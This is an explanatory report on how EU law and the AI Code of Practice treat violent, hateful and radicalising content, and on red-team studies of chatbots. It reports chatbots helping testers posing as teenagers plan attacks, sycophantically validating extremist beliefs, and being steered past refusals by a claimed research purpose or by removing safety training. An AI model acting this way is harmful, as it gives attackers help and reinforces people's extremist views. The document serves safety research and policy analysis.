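# Illegal, violent, hateful and radicalising content as a risk of general-purpose AI models

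## What does the EU Code of Practice require about this kind of content?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced AI models to consider the risk of illegal, violent, hateful and radicalising content. This includes terrorist propaganda, incitement against a minority, encouragement to attack someone and sexual images of children that a general-purpose AI model produces or helps a person to produce. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The risk is not one of the four that developers who sign the Code must always assess, so how much a developer does about it depends largely on the developer's own analysis.

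The Code exists to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that contains one, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and standing instructions. Some of the safeguards that keep a chatbot from writing propaganda, such as an output filter, are part of the system, so another company can use the same model without them. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, the model developer's duties apply whether it offers the model alone or inside a product.

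The heaviest duties apply to developers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer carries out. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still has that figure. According to the Commission's guidance, it can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. A developer in this class must test its model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

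The answer depends on what "systemic risk" means. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model to their users.

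The European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows that the Act's preamble includes "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among its examples of systemic risks. But a recital only guides the reading of an article, and the EU's Court of Justice has held repeatedly that a preamble has no binding force of its own. Anyone relying on the recital's mention of illegal content must therefore still check the conditions in Article 3(65). The recital also doesn't use the words "violent", "hateful" or "radicalising", which came from the independent experts who drafted the Code.

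The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers who haven't signed must still meet their duties under the Act, and must show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. The Commission says the Code adds no obligations. It has been able to enforce the Act's obligations with fines since 2 August 2026, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

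### What the four adjectives cover

Appendix 1.1 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers this kind of content. It lists five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", among them risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The appendix names two kinds of such material, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII), and introduces them with the word "including". The chapter's glossary defines that word as introducing a minimum, so a signatory who considers content risks at all has to consider those two.

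"Illegal" is the most clearly defined of the four adjectives, though the definitions come from laws outside the Code. A 2017 directive obliges member states to criminalise public provocation to commit terrorist offences, and instruction in making explosives or weapons for terrorist purposes. A 2021 regulation lets national authorities order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within an hour, but exempts material shared for education, journalism, art or research. The main EU law on hate speech, a 2008 framework decision, requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. A 2024 directive adds online incitement on grounds of gender. Some national laws go further. Germany, for instance, punishes most public displays of Nazi symbols, while some other member states do not, yet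 a developer normally releases the same model in all of them.

Most of these offences also concern what a person says in public. A chatbot that drafts an inciting post for one user in a private chat has not published anything, and the offence usually occurs when the user posts it. CSAM is different because EU law also covers its production and possession.

"Violent", "hateful" and "radicalising" can all describe lawful speech. War reports are violent, and so is much crime fiction. Contempt for a religious group can be hateful without amounting to incitement. "Radicalising" is the hardest to apply because it describes an effect on a reader, not a property of a text. Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to adopt extremist ideas and, in some cases, to support or commit violence. The same manifesto may help radicalise one reader and give another material for a thesis. The Code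 of Practice defines "deception" and "insider threats" in its glossary, but not "illegal", "violent", "hateful" or "radicalising". It does ask signatories to resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code also puts freedom of expression and information on the same list of things at risk, so a developer that deals with hateful content by making its model refuse every question about extremism creates another of the listed problems.

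The law on CSAM and NCII has recently become much more specific, but at the level of AI systems rather than models. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate either kind of material. The ban applies to the company that sells a system if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. The amendments contain no equivalent ban for violent, hateful or radicalising text, and they did not change the definition of systemic risk.

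### From a list of candidates to a systemic risk

Measure 2.1 of the chapter contains two routes by which a signatory identifies systemic risks. One is automatic. Appendix 1.4 names four "specified" systemic risks, and every signatory must treat them as identified:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
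- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The signatory has to determine whether any other risk is systemic. It first lists the risks that could come from the model and could be systemic, using the types in Appendix 1.1. It takes account of general research and incident records, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It next analyses the nature (Appendix 1.2) and sources (Appendix 1.3) of each listed risk, and then decides which are systemic risks of this particular model.

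The Code lists nine characteristics for the "nature" of a risk. Three are essential and restate the Act's definition. The other six are contributing, and the drafters did not weight them or specify how many a risk must have. These characteristics could be applied, for example, to the risk from a model that writes hateful posts cheaply in many languages.

| Characteristic | Status | The model that writes hateful posts |
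|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Doubtful, since weaker models can write such posts too |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Plausible, through reach or through harm to fundamental rights and public security |
| Impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Essential | Yes; many products can inherit the same weakness |
| Increases with capabilities, or may emerge at their frontier | Contributing | Partly; better models are more fluent, above all in smaller languages |
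| Increases with reach | Contributing | Yes |
| High velocity | Contributing | Yes; a script can order posts faster than moderators can read them |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | Possible, for example if a campaign sets off unrest |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Mixed; platforms delete posts, but copies and the harm to targets remain |
| Asymmetric impact | Contributing | Yes; one person can do the work of many |

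Several of the sources of systemic risk listed in Appendix 1.3 also fit the example closely: scalability, discriminatory bias, the number of users, how easily someone can remove a model's guardrails, and the number and motivation of people who want to misuse the model.

The hateful-posts model does well on reach and scale, but the condition at the top of the table is harder to meet. The risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed the best. A crude racist post takes very little skill, and a model far behind the frontier can produce thousands of them. If the danger would be about as great with last year's models, it is hard to call it specific to high-impact capabilities. The danger grows as models improve, but that doesn't help much, because the drafters made growth with capability a contributing characteristic and specificity a separate,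 essential one. The chairs of the group that wrote the chapter took the strict view. In the statement they issued with it, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", a reading that others dispute.

A lot therefore depends on how the signatory describes the risk. "Hateful text" would probably not qualify. A narrower candidate has a better chance, such as an AI agent that runs hundreds of accounts in idiomatic Maltese or Latvian, answers replies, and adjusts its arguments to each reader. If only the strongest models can do that reliably, the capability condition seems to be met. But this candidate also resembles harmful manipulation, which signatories must assess anyway and whose description in the Code mentions personalised targeting and "exploitation based on protected characteristics". Some of the most serious radicalising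 uses may therefore be covered by the mandatory assessment of harmful manipulation, but others won't be. Help with a nerve agent falls under the specified risk of chemical weapons, but help with a pipe bomb or a knife attack falls under none of the four specified risks and, like hateful posts, has to go through the candidate list.

### What follows from the decision

If a signatory identifies this kind of content as a systemic risk, it must write scenarios for how the harm could come about and run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing. It must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and continue monitoring after release.

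A signatory must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other identified risk, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This exception makes sense for hateful content. Current models can all write it, so an unreached capability tier would be rather artificial. A more useful criterion might be how often the model complies with such requests when a determined user tries to get round its refusals. However, outsiders will find it harder to compare companies' criteria.

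The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already gone through the process or the signatory has searched early and found nobody suitable. The signatory reports all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the market. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

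If a signatory decides that the risk from hateful or radicalising content is not systemic, almost none of these requirements apply, and the Code requires no scenario, evaluation or outside tester for it. The remaining duties are mostly paperwork, though they have some value. Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe how the signatory went through the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, and the signatory must keep a record of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks. The measure doesn't require a reasoned answer on each risk, so a signatory could probably satisfy it in a few paragraphs.

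Signatories must report serious incidents whether or not they have ever classed violent content as a systemic risk. If a signatory learns that its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a death, it has ten days to submit a first report. For a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, it has fifteen days. The company must then consider such incidents the next time it compiles its list of candidate risks, along with anything the AI Office chooses to communicate. The Office can therefore press signatories on violent content without amending the Code. Its public emphasis has so far been broad. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission summarised what the most advanced developers must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and "threats to fundamental rights".

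## What do models do when tested with extremist and violent requests?

In 2020 Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 needed only a few examples to write convincingly in the style of extremists. In 2024 Gabriel Weimann and colleagues sent five AI platforms 2,250 terrorism-related requests, some direct and some indirect. The safeguards failed at rates that *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) calls meaningful.

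Three more studies came out in 2026. One is about practical help for attackers, another about conversations with people who hold hateful beliefs, and the third about teenagers who seem to be planning an attack. Their headline failure rates vary from 3% to 75%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Practical help for an attacker

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, launched in July 2026, tests whether a model will help someone prepare an act of terrorism. The testers questioned 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter them, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. They used no jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), asked no follow-up questions and didn't try again after a refusal. This first run covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the testers had listed. Each model gave roughly 90 answers,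 or three or four for each type of misuse, so the overall figures are much more reliable than any finding about how one model handles one type of request.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London non-profit's launch announcement for its benchmark, reports that about a third of the models' answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so anyone who read only the first line would have scored them as safe.

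The testers made each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher. Compliance rose from 17% with the harmful purpose to 42% with the research one. Developers intend some of that gap, because historians and content moderators have good reasons to ask about terrorist tactics. But the technical content of the request was the same and the model couldn't check the claim, so an attacker can get the same answers by pretending to be a researcher.

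Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, buying firearms and improvised chemical weapons. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection or using AI agents to plan and act. The low refusal rate for chemical weapons is surprising because chemical attacks are among the Code's four specified risks, though the sample included models from two companies that have not signed the Code, Meta and DeepSeek.

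Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, so the ranking did not separate open models from closed ones. Two models from Mistral, which has signed the Code, ranked near the bottom. Two altered copies of open-weight models ranked beside or below them, complying with 89% and 100% of requests. People can remove the safety training from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies. The headline average of about 33% includes the altered copies. Without them it would fall to about 28%, if all their compliant answers gave usable help.

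### Is the information online anyway?

The usual reply to results like these is that terrorist manuals have been online for decades, so a model that repeats them changes little. On this view, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning what a model adds beyond what a person could have found or done in similar time without it.

The benchmark attempts to measure this directly. For each request, software ran the equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. The model's answer was then graded on how much it added to those results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the grading also has to account for accuracy, because confident but false answers give no uplift. Of the 27 models, 15 produced at least one answer on those subjects or explosives that went beyond the search results. Nine produced answers that were technically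 accurate and specific enough to act on.

This is a decent answer to the simplest form of the objection, because at least some of the time these models do more than a search engine would. But the comparison depends on how good the searching was, and a determined person has weeks rather than minutes and may also have books or contacts. Nobody in the test tried to follow the instructions, and a text that graders find useful may still leave a novice stuck at the first practical difficulty.

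The comparison may also understate uplift. A model can correct a user's mistakes, answer the next question and respond as if the plan is worth pursuing, which a search engine doesn't do. Someone who is radicalising alone might get more from many small pieces of help and encouragement than from any single piece of information. That seems plausible, but a test made of single questions can't show whether this happens.

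A second run followed in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), it covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, some of which began with the user saying he was a terrorist. Three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, so it could refuse every other request and still fail. This standard is reasonable where a single answer might contribute to many deaths, but it doesn't measure how often a model helps.

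Some coverage described the results imprecisely. The headline *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes a likelihood that the pass mark can't establish, and *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) rounds up considerably from 60%. The October figure also doesn't show that models got worse after July, because July's headline figure was a share of answers, not of models.

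### Conversations about hateful beliefs

People who drift towards extremism may well talk to a chatbot about their grievances, though most never ask one for a weapon. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examined such conversations for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for the work.

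Each conversation covered antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, with an analyst playing a user who was in one of three phases. The user was curious about extremist ideas, already committed to them, or thinking about acting on them. Two analysts separately took each of ten chatbots through all nine combinations of topic and phase, producing 180 conversations of ten exchanges each, or 1,800 responses. Both analysts scored every response from one (no risk) to five (critical). A four meant that the chatbot clearly validated harmful beliefs or hostility, and a five meant that it endorsed or facilitated harm.

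Most of the high-risk responses (those scored four or five) came from Arya, a chatbot from the far-right-friendly social network Gab. Of Arya's 180 responses, 162 were high-risk, or 90%. The other nine chatbots, all mainstream products, gave 54 high-risk responses out of 1,620, or about 3%. The combined rate for all ten would be 12%, but that would mostly reflect Arya's responses, so Dukić and colleagues rightly report Arya separately.

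The rate of high-risk responses, one in 30 overall, varied widely between chatbots. Nomi, a companion chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner to its user, gave 22 of the 54 high-risk responses. Google's Gemini gave 14, while ChatGPT and Claude gave none. The three companions in the sample (Nomi, Replika and Character.ai) gave high-risk responses about 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the six mainstream general-purpose chatbots. The companions were also much more likely to agree with the user. Nearly half of Nomi's responses and over 40% of Replika's accepted what the user said without challenge.

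Companions may be more dangerous by design, but three products are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and Character.ai had a lower average risk score than Gemini. Part of the gap may also come from the set-up. The analysts had to give each companion a personality, and the traits they chose included "edgy", "judgement-free" and "loyal", which presumably made it less likely to refuse requests. The results are still relevant because some users will choose similar traits.

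Risk scores also rose as conversations went on. The average for the mainstream chatbots was 1.6 in the first exchange and 2.1 in the tenth. Both figures are close to "low risk", but some chatbots' scores rose much more. Nomi's started at 1.4 and rose by 1.5 points. In some cases, it rejected an extremist claim early on and adopted it by the end. Replika's score rose by 0.8 and DeepSeek's by 0.5, while Claude's didn't change.

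One explanation for the increase is that a chatbot's early caution fades as a conversation gets longer. Another is that the analysts pushed harder, because only the first two prompts in each conversation were fixed and they could improvise when they noticed a chatbot validating something harmful. A chatbot that did so once would then face more pressure than one that didn't. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but it makes its size hard to interpret.

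No chatbot encouraged violence, and even Arya argued for legal means. The most common harm was validating or introducing conspiracy theories, which occurred in 121 of the 216 high-risk responses. Arya again skews the total, because it produced 104 of the 121. Among the mainstream chatbots, conspiracy theories and encouragement to take political action, such as protesting, each appeared in 17 responses. Nine more mainstream responses were vague or permissive about violence, all when the simulated user was thinking about acting.

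That last result is worrying because a chatbot should be most careful in those conversations. Average risk barely changed between the phases, at 1.8 for the curious user, 1.6 for the committed one and 1.7 for the one considering action. Replika responded to one antisemitic prompt by thanking the user for a pair of jeans, but changing the subject is not much of a safeguard.

All these scores describe texts, not their effect on readers. The study had no real users whose beliefs might have changed, and the researchers note that little data links such conversations to people's later behaviour.

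### Teenagers who seem to be planning an attack

*Killer Apps* has by far the most alarming numbers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published it with CNN in March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots, which Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios, set in the United States and Ireland, included school shootings, synagogue bombings and assassinations of politicians.

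The supposed teenagers began with distress or grievance and moved gradually towards planning an attack, as eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes. Their prompts also contained clues to their motives, such as racist or antisemitic remarks. The researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot, according to Gizmodo.

Ten chatbots helped three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged the user in only 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The title quotes one chatbot's farewell to a would-be school shooter. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped 100% of the time and Meta AI 97%, according to ASIS, a professional association for security managers. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not.

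Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. The average for all ten models was 12%, so the other nine averaged about 5%. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 cases (68%), so it sometimes discouraged the user without fully refusing.

The help included advice on where to buy weapons and which ones would do the most harm, as well as maps of schools and political offices, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). A teenager could find some of this with an ordinary map or shop search. CCDH's published rates are a weak measure of uplift because, unlike the terrorism benchmark's, they don't subtract what a search would have found.

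These tests are better for measuring whether a chatbot detects signs of danger in a conversation. In one, the user asked where to buy knives in Dublin after asking about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. Claude refused, citing the pattern of questions. The information was easy to find elsewhere, but the chatbot could detect the danger from the earlier questions and perhaps direct the user to help.

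The study has other limits. Two attempts at each combination can show that a chatbot fails, but not how reliably it does so. Gizmodo cautions about the study's narrow scope and its statistics. The tests date from November and December 2025, and Meta and Microsoft say they have since made fixes. But CCDH did have experts validate the work and people annotate the responses. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, which builds a later benchmark, treats this as an example to learn from.

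### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as a bad result | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 models, mostly open-weight, with single questions | Usable help beyond a web search | About 33% of answers |
| Dukić and colleagues | Nine mainstream chatbots, in ten-exchange conversations about hateful beliefs | A risk score of four or five | About 3% of responses |
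| *Killer Apps* | Ten consumer chatbots, in conversations that build towards an attack | Practical help with planning | About 75% of responses |

The studies measured different things, so the results in the last column are not a range of estimates for a single quantity. A list of knife shops would count as help in *Killer Apps*, but probably not as uplift in the terrorism benchmark. The ISD analysts mostly discussed ideas with the chatbots, which therefore had fewer chances to give practical help. The studies also tested different products, and a downloaded model may lack a consumer chatbot's filters.

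How safely a chatbot responds can depend heavily on what it is asked. ChatGPT gave no high-risk responses in the ISD study, but it was among the eight chatbots that helped the supposed teenagers more than half the time. Apparently, a chatbot can argue well with a bigot and still fail to spot an attacker. A developer that tested only one of these abilities could accurately report an excellent result while missing a serious weakness.

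Claude came first or joint first in all three studies, though they tested different versions of it, which suggests that the other models' failures are avoidable. But all three studies used only harmful requests or suspicious users, so a chatbot that refused to discuss extremism with anyone would have scored very well, even though it would have been useless to a teacher preparing a lesson on the Holocaust. Judging a safeguard also requires knowing how often it blocks legitimate questions.

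### Newer tests and developers' own results

Later tests suggest that the weaknesses have persisted. For *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman held long conversations with four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026 about the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. In about one in three attempts, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. Those harms extend well beyond extremism, so this isn't a rate for terrorist or hateful material. Given the same request, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT fell in between. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) covers a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators reported in November that they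 had used AI models to plan "viable" attacks despite the safeguards.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has built Elevate, a benchmark that tests 11 chatbots on the earlier stages of radicalisation. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, explained the design to Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. In some scenarios the user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or withhold something. In others the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. Separating the two makes sense given how differently ChatGPT performed in the ISD and CCDH studies.

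A chatbot fails an Elevate scenario if a majority of the judges say so. The foundation didn't require unanimity because people disagree about when venting becomes dangerous, including the experts it consulted and the people who scored the conversations. The same disagreement presumably affects the scores in the other studies, but it is easy to overlook when a study publishes a single number.

Developers have tested far more of their own models than outsiders have, but publish little on this subject. Heath, an outside tester for OpenAI and Anthropic, compared system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes extremism as a category in its benchmark of disallowed content. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions extremism as a scenario in which testers tried to make the models misbehave. Google's card for Gemini 3.5-Flash has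 nothing similar. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so a reader can't tell whether a good result covers bomb-making, recruitment posts or a long conversation with an angry teenager.

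## How do extremists use generative AI, and does it change the threat?

Extremists use generative AI mostly to make and translate propaganda. Some have also asked chatbots for help with an attack, and in at least one case a chatbot seems to have encouraged a man who was planning to kill. The evidence that these things happen is much stronger than the evidence that they have made extremists more dangerous.

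### Propaganda and hateful material

Supporters of Islamic State began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023, according to *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* by Broekaert and Clarke, who follow the group's online networks. The first users were mostly young supporters rather than the group's official media, and they made images and memes. That year Tech Against Terrorism archived more than 5,000 AI-made items from terrorists and violent extremists. This was a small fraction of the extremist material found in a year, according to DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists*.

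After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Other supporters argued about whether their religion allowed them to use tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos they blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on depicting living beings.

In June 2025, Islamic State Khorasan Province, the branch based in Afghanistan and Pakistan, became the first to advise supporters on AI. Its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, said every Muslim had a personal religious duty to use AI. The publishers soon retracted this as a mistake, perhaps because other jihadists had ridiculed it, but left the rest of the article in place. The advice was mostly about privacy, and a list of permitted uses included translation, media campaigns and ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke considered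 the advice amateurish. A detection tool classed one passage, which urged readers to learn about AI, as entirely machine-written. Neither of the magazine's two bulletins on AI discussed planning attacks.

The far right has used AI imagery more widely, including in anti-immigration campaigns in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland, but even its output contains little AI-generated material. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), cites an analysis of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities. About 2% of the posts between January and May 2025 contained AI-generated material.

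A few posts with AI-made images have reached large audiences. After a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, one such post got about 900,000 views and introduced the slogan "Protect our children", according to CREST's *Technology Evolves the Tactics*. A new TikTok account with AI-made protest posters quickly reached 57,000 views. Tech Against Terrorism linked the spread of those posters to coordinated bots, so some of the views may not have come from people. It is also unclear how much the AI-made image contributed to the 900,000 views, because the public was already furious and an ordinary photograph with the same slogan might have done just as well.

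Wells found little evidence that extremist material online had surged, or that AI-made propaganda had reached new groups or had more effect on its audience. The AI newsreader didn't become a standard format either. Broekaert and Clarke also found little sign of larger audiences or more recruits, though they point out that a few new supporters can be enough for an attack.

### Help with preparing violence

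The most widely quoted figures come from Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker. By July 2026 it listed over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorist, extremist or mass violence, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

A death is "linked" to AI if someone used AI in the attack, even if the attacker would have killed the same people without it. A count of linked deaths doesn't distinguish between an attacker who learned something essential from a chatbot, one who confirmed what he already knew, and one who only used it to tidy up a manifesto. The number of cases alone also doesn't show that the danger is growing. If half the teenagers in a country use chatbots, about half of its teenage attackers will probably have used them too,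 even if the chatbots contributed nothing.

The tracker almost certainly misses cases too. Many foiled plots never become public, and investigators don't always release what they find on a suspect's devices. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, made a narrower count in *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026). It identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) found that plotters used AI to learn techniques, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics in conversation with it.

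A car bomb killed people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. In a May 2026 charge sheet cited in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleges that the main accused, who was linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a weapon. Tech Against Terrorism also treats the attack as AI-assisted, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Even if the allegation is true, it is unclear whether the attacker could have learned enough from YouTube alone.

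In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot but found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The logs are good evidence of what he was thinking about, but it is much less clear whether ChatGPT brought him any closer to an attack.

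Before the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had flagged the suspect's conversations and banned the account, but had not alerted the police. A ban may stop someone from getting more help from one chatbot, but it does little to change an intention to kill. Reporting every violent conversation would mean reporting novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts, who also write about violence. OpenAI has since announced a feature that directs users who show signs of radicalisation to support from people and chatbots. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that the shooting may have prompted it.

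### Can a conversation radicalise someone?

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had talked for several weeks to "Sarai", a chatbot on the companion app Replika, which he regarded as his partner and as an angel he would rejoin after death. He called himself a "Sikh Sith assassin", after the villains in *Star Wars*, and said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. The chatbot's replies allegedly indulged the fantasy.

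Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, discussed the case in his annual report, published in July 2025. Hall saw the popularity of "sex-chatbots" as a warning that chatbots built by terrorists could radicalise people too. He tested the idea on Character.ai, where users create their own characters. A character presented as an Islamic State commander tried to recruit him, though its creator had apparently made it as a joke or a provocation. Hall didn't claim that terrorists were already recruiting this way.

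Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, accepts the warning but questions the comparison with sex-chatbots, because the popularity of AI romance is weak evidence of demand for terrorist chatbots. Someone would also have to find such a chatbot and keep talking to it, unless terrorists could make chatbots that contacted people first. Hall described Chail's case as the only one he knew of in which a chatbot had discussed planning an attack. That was out of date by December 2025, but Allen still considered Chail's the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped to radicalise someone towards political violence. A French case then before the courts suggested a similar role for a chatbot.

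Chail's case is a poor basis for a general rule, because he had mental health problems and nobody can know what he would have done without Sarai. But it does show that a chatbot can be dangerous without containing any extremist propaganda. Sarai was a commercial companion, and apparently it was dangerous simply because it agreed with Chail. The "sycophancy" that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's testers found in Nomi and Replika is therefore worrying even if no terrorist group ever builds a chatbot.

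In an experiment for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave Americans articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, or articles that GPT-3 had written to make the same points. Among people who read neither version, about 24% agreed with the main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. So even a model from 2020 could write propaganda almost as persuasive as the human kind.

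Conversation with a chatbot can change more firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo talked with more than 2,000 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed, and argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. In later experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model instructed to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about raised belief in them about as effectively as it could lower it. This fits ICCT's earlier argument that the qualities that could make chatbots radicalise people could also make them useful against radicalisation.

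The evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Broekaert and Clarke cite studies in which AI-enabled microtargeting worked for political messages, and they expect Islamic State to try it. But Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive but that tailoring them to the reader did not make them significantly more so.

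These experiments fall far short of measuring radicalisation. The participants were mostly ordinary volunteers who answered a survey after reading an article or having a short conversation. Agreeing slightly more with a claim about foreign policy is very different from joining an extremist movement, and very few people who hold extremist beliefs ever attack anyone. Researchers can't ethically try to make people violent. Radicalisation may also take months and involve friends, family, humiliation or illness, none of which a survey experiment reproduces. The results make it plausible that a chatbot could move someone a step closer to extremism, but they can't show how often this happens or whether the person would have taken that step anyway.

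### The sceptical case

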